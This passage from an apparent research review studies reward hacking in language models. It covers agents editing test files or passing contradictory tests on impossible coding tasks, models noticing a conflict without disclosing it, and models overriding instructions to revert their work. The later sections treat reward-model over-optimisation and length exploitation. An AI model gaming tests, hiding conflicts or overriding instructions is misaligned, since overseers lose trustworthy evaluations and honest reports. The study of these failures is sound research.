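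The tests were altered in two ways. A *one-off* change replaces one expected result with a wrong one. A *conflicting* change adds a check that contradicts an existing one. The tasks were 103 self-contained programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. The main prompt told agents to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. When models were allowed several attempts, with feedback after each failure, their average pass rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought that rate close to zero, but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

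Some of the altered tests were faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the alteration broke the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. Zhong and colleagues had checked that the altered tests rejected the original correct solution, but a broken file rejects every solution, so this check wouldn't have caught the problem. If the same files were broken in their experiment, GPT-5's rate on the remaining tasks could be from 72% to 90% for one-off changes and from 43% to 67% for conflicting ones, depending on how many of the broken tasks it had passed.

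Two studies found opposite relationships between task difficulty and gaming. Zhong and colleagues found that models passed the altered, impossible version of a task more often when the original was easy. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on twenty tasks that they could in principle solve honestly, and found that more models tended to try to game the reward on harder tasks. The studies' designs may explain the difference. A model that can solve a task honestly doesn't need a shortcut. When the task is impossible, honest work never passes, and if the original task was easy, the model soon has only the altered test left to deal with.

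### How much the instructions change

Small changes to the prompt could greatly alter the rates. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The two loosest told the model to follow the specification without modifying the tests, and one of them also told it to pass all the tests. With either prompt, GPT-5 and o3 each passed over 85% of the tasks. The strictest prompt, which told the model to stop if it found a flawed test, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The wording made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original tasks, so a large change in reliance on the tests again did not show up in ordinary accuracy.

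In another experiment, agents could end the run by flagging the task for a person to look at. The table gives rates on conflicting tasks, along with the change in log odds:

| Change | Model and tasks | Rate before | Rate after | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% | −7.0 |
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% | −0.5 |
| Stricter prompt | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% | −0.2 |
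| Option to flag the task | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% | −2.5 |
| Option to flag the task | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% | −2.0 |

A similar change in the prompt's wording shifted the log odds for GPT-5 by 7.0 on puzzles and 0.5 on software repairs. If the prompt were one more cue with a fixed weight, the two shifts should have been similar. But the settings also differed in other ways, such as the puzzles coming without tools. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models are more inclined to exploit tests when they have tools, because most of their training involves them.

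*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested newer models on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The prompt told the agent to follow the specification and not to modify the test file, and stated that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. An episode counted against the agent if it edited the test file or wrote a program that passed the contradictory test.

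GPT-5.6 Sol did one or the other in 86% of episodes, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Of the two models added later, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3, one had a rate of 69% and the other 100%. When Ozer and Nti added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests, the rate was zero for all seven models. Each model ran only 40 episodes in that condition, so any single model could still have a true rate of up to about 7%.

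### A stable weight or a reading of the instructions?

Ozer and Nti's original prompt asks for two things that can't both be done. An agent that passes all the tests may have decided that the user cares most about acceptance. This can be sensible in ordinary software work, since specifications go out of date and a test may record what people now expect of the program. Adding one clarifying sentence removed the behaviour entirely, so the high rates seem mainly to reflect how the models resolve an ambiguity in the prompt.

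Models differ in how they resolve a conflict between the proxy and the intended goal. The two Claude models gave priority to the specification every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same wording, did not always do so. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen and DeepSeek recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. Asking models about their attitudes was no substitute for the test, because GPT-5.6 Sol had never endorsed a shortcut when Ozer and Nti gave it hypothetical dilemmas.

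GPT-5's results on SWE-bench are harder to explain as an interpretation of the instructions. It passed 54% of the conflicting tasks even though the prompt told it to stop if it found flawed tests. An agent could treat a single altered test as a correction to the specification, but it can't treat two contradictory tests that way, because no sensible program satisfies both. This difference may explain some of the drop from 76% to 54% between the variants, though contradictory tests may also be harder to pass.

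The August 2026 post *why do models task game* presents evidence against both simple accounts. DeepSeek V4 Pro's behaviour changed with its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success, which wouldn't happen if it were following a crude fixed habit. The evidence on oversight shows only that such beliefs can matter, since it starts from a kind of episode that occurred twice in 77 runs. Several models also overrode explicit instructions to revert their work, or kept optimising after learning that no more was needed, which is hard to explain as an attempt to follow instructions. Models that gamed tasks more often were also more likely to invent answers to questions about a fictional command-line tool. That correlation suggests a more general tendency, although differences in developers' priorities could also produce it.

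To judge whether an evaluation is valid, the US standards agency NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or what the prompt said. By that definition, every pass on an impossible task is cheating. This is reasonable for deciding whether to trust a benchmark score, but a developer who wants to know how the agent will behave under other instructions needs cheating rates from more than one prompt.

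A maze agent's weights are fixed once training ends, so repeating a test on the same agent should give about the same result. For a language-model agent, the rate depends on the combination of model, instructions and tasks, and, as with shape and texture, on how strong each cue is in the test items. Comparing models under one prompt still shows which of them lean more towards the tests in that setting. A fuller measurement would vary how clearly the prompt prioritizes the specification and find the point at which each model switches to following it. Zhong and colleagues did a coarse version of this with four prompts. On the LiveCodeBench puzzles, GPT-5 switched almost completely under the strictest prompt, while o3 still followed the tests a third of the time.

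## What does measured reliance predict about optimising the proxy?

When developers use a reward model to select answers or train a language model, they favour answers that score higher than those researchers used to measure reliance. The cue weights only partly determine whether these answers are also better, as a simple worked example shows.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Suppose a language model's answers vary independently in quality $q$ and length $\ell$, both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A reward model scores each answer $0.3q + 0.7\ell$. In *best-of-n selection*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

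The scores have a variance of $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$ and a standard deviation of 0.762. Let $m_n$ be how many standard deviations above the mean the highest of $n$ scores lies on average. For 16 answers it is 1.77. To find how much of each cue comes with a high score, divide the cue's covariance with the score (0.3 or 0.7) by the score's variance, then multiply by the rise in the score:

$$\text{quality gain} = \frac{0.3}{0.58}\times 0.762\,m_{16} = 0.394 \times 1.77 = 0.70$$

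$$\text{length gain} = \frac{0.7}{0.58}\times 0.762\,m_{16} = 0.919 \times 1.77 = 1.62$$

On average, the chosen answer is 0.70 standard deviations better than a random one and 1.62 standard deviations longer. Quality has 30% of the weight but accounts for only 16% ($0.09/0.58$) of the rise in the score, because each cue's contribution is proportional to the square of its weight.

If extra length does no harm, the developer gains from this selection. Suppose instead that each unit of length lowers an answer's true value by $c$ units of quality, making it $q - c\ell$. Selection then changes the true value by $m_n(0.394 - 0.919c)$. Since $m_n$ is positive for any $n$ above 1, the sign of the change depends only on $c$. If $c$ exceeds $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43, selection does harm at every such $n$, and the harm grows with more candidates.

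The cost could also grow with the square of length, because a slightly long answer is a minor nuisance and a very long one is hard to use. Let the true value be $q - 0.1\ell^2$. If the winning score is $z$ standard deviations above the mean, the answer's length averages $0.919z$, with a remaining variance of 0.155. The average of $\ell^2$ is therefore $0.845\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] + 0.155$. Compared with a random answer, the true value changes by

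$$0.394\,m_n - 0.0845\,\big(\mathbb{E}[z^2] - 1\big).$$

The first term grows in proportion to $m_n$ and the second roughly with its square, so the second eventually wins:

| Candidates | Quality gain | Length gain | Change in true value, cost $0.5\ell$ | Change in true value, cost $0.1\ell^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.95 | −0.07 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 1.62 | −0.12 | 0.49 |
| 70 | 0.94 | 2.19 | −0.16 | 0.53 |
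| 1,000 | 1.28 | 2.98 | −0.21 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 1.52 | 3.54 | −0.25 | 0.34 |

With the squared cost, true value peaks near 70 candidates and then declines slowly. Selection does worse than picking an answer at random only at about a million candidates. The reward model's weights are the same in both columns, but selection helps over any practical range with the squared cost and does harm from the start in the other column.

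### What the weights leave out

The gains also depend on how much the candidates vary. If the weights stay the same but length has a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, selecting from 16 answers raises quality by 1.15 and length by only 0.67. Selection can't favour long answers if the language model always writes about the same amount.

Selection can even change an attribute that has no effect on the score. In an earlier example, a reward model penalised sloppy spelling and ignored sentiment, but 60% of negative answers and 20% of positive ones had sloppy spelling. If half of all answers are positive, choosing the better-scoring of two raises the positive share from 50% to 60%, because answers without sloppy spelling are more often positive. The attribute effect of sentiment is zero, so it would not have predicted this change, but the naive comparison of averages would have predicted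 its direction correctly.

Training differs from selection because it can produce answers that the original model would rarely have written. It might correct the spelling without changing the sentiment. Suppose, for example, that the effort needed to change a cue grows with the square of the change, and that changing length takes a quarter of the effort of changing quality by the same amount. The best use of a fixed amount of effort then adds 9.3 units of length for every unit of quality, compared with 2.3 under selection. Optimisation starts to do harm overall when the harm per unit of length exceeds 0.11, compared with 0.43 under selection.

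A weight measured on ordinary answers may not hold for optimised ones. With 1,000 candidates, the chosen answer is on average about three standard deviations longer than usual, and only about one ordinary answer in 700 is that long. The linear calculation overstates the problem if the reward model stops rewarding length beyond some point, and understates it if the model responds more strongly to extreme lengths.

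Rare scoring errors can matter more than any measured weight. Suppose one answer in 1,000 triggers a large error in its favour, regardless of its quality, and the errors vary so much in size that the largest one always decides the winner. With 16 candidates, such an error rarely occurs, and the quality gain is 0.69. The gain rises to 0.87 with 70 candidates, then falls to 0.47 with 1,000 and 0.01 with 5,000. Heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often than normally distributed ones, have this kind of effect. A test on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably miss such rare errors.

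Under strong optimisation, a small difference in weight can also cause a large change in behaviour. Suppose a model can learn one of two strategies, one with quality 2 and length 1 and the other with quality 0 and length 2. If length has 66% of the weight and quality has the rest, the first strategy scores higher (1.34 against 1.32). If length has 67%, the second scores higher (1.34 against 1.33), and a model that maximises the score switches to the strategy with zero quality. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues more generally that optimising a misspecified reward may cause a sudden jump in behaviour.

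### Over-optimisation of reward models

The rise and fall of true value in the last column of the table is called *over-optimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

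They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised and original distributions of answers. For best-of-n selection, it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 1.8 for 16 candidates and 10 for 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

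The second is for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Since $m_n$ is roughly $\sqrt{2}\,d$, the squared-cost example has approximately the same form, with $\alpha = 0.56$ and $\beta = 0.17$. But many mechanisms could produce such a curve, so the match doesn't mean that length caused the decline in their experiment.

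They also derive the rule that produced the 16% above. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and the true score and noise are both normally distributed, the true score's share of any gain equals its share of the variance. Under this rule, the true score never falls as the proxy score rises. The gold score did fall, so such noise can't fully explain the result. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation that takes answers outside the range on which the reward model was trained. For example, a reward model trained only on data in which longer answers are better keeps rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers.

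Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, so the gold score declined less. More training comparisons helped too, but without a clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They model optimisation as choosing among independent normal draws, as in the example, when the chooser knows only the results of $M$ noisy comparisons. If the KL divergence may not exceed $K$, the possible gain grows roughly as

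$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

To get any benefit from one more unit of KL, a developer therefore needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It has no term for what the reward model responds to. The amount of preference data and optimisation can thus predict much of the achievable gain without any measurement of reliance, though the formula doesn't give the size of a later decline.

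### Proxies that correlate with the truth

Optimising against a reward model can lower true quality even if the model's scores correlated with quality beforehand. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the language model before optimisation. It defines *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy earned. An improvement over the base policy therefore doesn't count as hacking, even if it falls well short of the best possible result. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) similarly measures harm against what would happen if nobody deployed the agent.

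In the example with the squared cost, the score has a correlation of 0.39 with true value, so it is a proxy by this definition, and selecting among more than a million candidates would be reward hacking. With a linear cost above 0.43, the correlation is negative from the start, so the score isn't a proxy for true value.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. With correlation $\rho$, changes $\Delta$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ under the base policy,

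$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far behaviour has moved from the base policy, and it penalises behaviour that used to be very rare more heavily than KL does. For best-of-n selection it equals $n^2/(2n-1) - 1$. With two candidates in the squared-cost example, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.08 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.22. With four or more candidates it guarantees no gain, although true value keeps rising up to 70 candidates. The bound must cover the worst case, in which the proxy's errors fall exactly on the behaviour that optimisation favours.

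The researchers then trained agents on correlated proxies in five environments, and without a penalty for leaving the base policy, all five ended up below it. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. In the language-model environment, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, the results were:

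| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base model | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty | 16.94 |

Optimising the same proxy led to a large loss or a small gain, depending on the penalty. The penalised results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer normally couldn't observe.

### Length after preference training

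Singhal and colleagues provide a rough test of whether the correlation between reward and length predicts what training does. Besides their three standard reward models, they trained others on altered preference data, then trained a language model against each with reinforcement learning. One alteration balanced the data so that the preferred answer was equally often the longer and the shorter. Another kept only examples on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. A third added pairs in which an answer to the right question beats an answer to a different one. Lengths are in tokens, and the last column shows how often simulated annotators preferred the result to that of the standard reward model:

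| Dataset (length before training) | Reward model's data | Correlation with length | Length after training | Preferred to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (100) | Standard | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| | Low-confidence | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| | Mismatched pairs added | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack (203) | Standard | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| | Mismatched pairs added | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| | Low-confidence | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
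| | Balanced | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| RLCD (59) | Standard | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| | Balanced | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| | Low-confidence | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |
| | Mismatched pairs added | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

On Stack, a lower correlation always went with shorter answers. On RLCD, the order was nearly reversed, and optimising against the reward model with the lowest correlation produced the longest answers. On WebGPT, correlations of 0.67 and 0.35 led to almost the same length. The correlation didn't predict the annotators' preferences any better.

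The correlations also underestimate how much training exploits length. In the selection example, length's share of the rise in the score equals its squared correlation with the score. By that rule, features other than length would account for 48% of the standard reward models' gain on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 55% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after training, and estimated the actual shares at 2%, 53% and 27%. A likely reason is that a language model can learn to write longer answers much faster than better ones. The gap is smallest on Stack, where the answers were already close to the length limit.

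The training method made a large difference even with the same reward model. On WebGPT, tripling the KL penalty reduced the final length from 230 tokens to 120, and standardising the rewards reduced it to 128. Annotators liked the results with standardised rewards about as much as the longer ones (49%).

Complete reliance on length didn't necessarily do visible damage either. The researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they were to a target length, which was longer than the original average. Models trained with this formula beat the original ones in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, while those trained with the learned reward models did so in 58%, 58% and 63%. Without a KL penalty, the formula's 56% and 64% fell to 53% and 51%. Language models judged the comparisons and may favour longer answers, so these win rates could hide some of the harm.

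### The same judge, different lengths

Liu, Harrington and colleagues ran a newer experiment in *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), which shares its title with the study of padded answers described earlier. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, to answer medical questions, using another language model to grade each answer against a rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's parameters, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added ones. The two models scored almost the same, 0.296 and 0.295, but the fully fine-tuned model's answers were more than twice as long. They averaged 2,930 characters to LoRA's 1,058 in the paper's text, and 3,869 to 1,629 in its table.

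The score alone doesn't establish that the extra length was worthless. It is the average on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading rubrics, and the grader was GPT-4o-mini, the same model that had supplied the training reward. The test also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which is roughly 4,000 characters. In the table, 43% of the fully fine-tuned model's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 1.4% of the LoRA model's.

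The cut-off probably lowered the score for full fine-tuning. On all 3,931 English prompts, with room for 8,192 tokens, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.339. The larger set wasn't easier, since the untrained model scored 0.257 on it and 0.266 on the smaller one. For a model trained with a different judge, gpt-oss-120b, 97% of answers reached the cut-off, and the model scored 0.208 on the smaller set but 0.322 on the larger one. The paper gives no score for the LoRA model on the larger set.

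Some of the higher score may be specific to the grader. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash regrade the answers on the large set, the score of the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge fell from 33.9 to 30.8 on a 100-point scale, while the score of one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 fell only from 33.8 to 33.2. This suggests that training had partly fitted the first model to its judge.

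The LoRA model also learned more slowly, so its answers may be shorter because it was optimised less, not because it was optimised in a better way. But a third run, with full fine-tuning and a length penalty, averaged 1,815 characters and scored 0.314 on the small set. Measuring GPT-4o-mini's reliance on length beforehand would have given the same number for the first two runs, even though their answers were very different.

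### Forecasting the damage

No study appears to have shown that a reliance score measured before training predicts how much harm optimisation will do. Reber and colleagues write that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute carries over to a language model trained on its scores. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked their retrained reward models with RewardBench, which they call a coarse measure of usefulness in later applications.

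*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) comes closer by reporting both reliance and training outcomes. Its reward model gave nearly the same average score to answers of every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. But that result is for mathematical reasoning, while the win rates after training are for open-ended dialogue. The paper calls sensitivity to length only a "plausible contributor" to reward hacking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives theoretical conditions linking preference data to a tilt in the reward, and that tilt to a drift in behaviour.

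Correcting reliance on a known cue may not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate, but didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A model that can no longer gain from length may exploit something else that nobody measured.

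A proper test would measure reliance in many reward models, train the same language model against each in the same way, and have the results judged by people or a grader not used in the training. It would also compare reliance with a simpler predictor, such as the reward model's error on held-out comparisons. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error performed equally well when used to choose among 1,000 answers, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Developers already calculate this error for every reward model, so a reliance score would be useful for forecasting only if it improved on forecasts based on the error.
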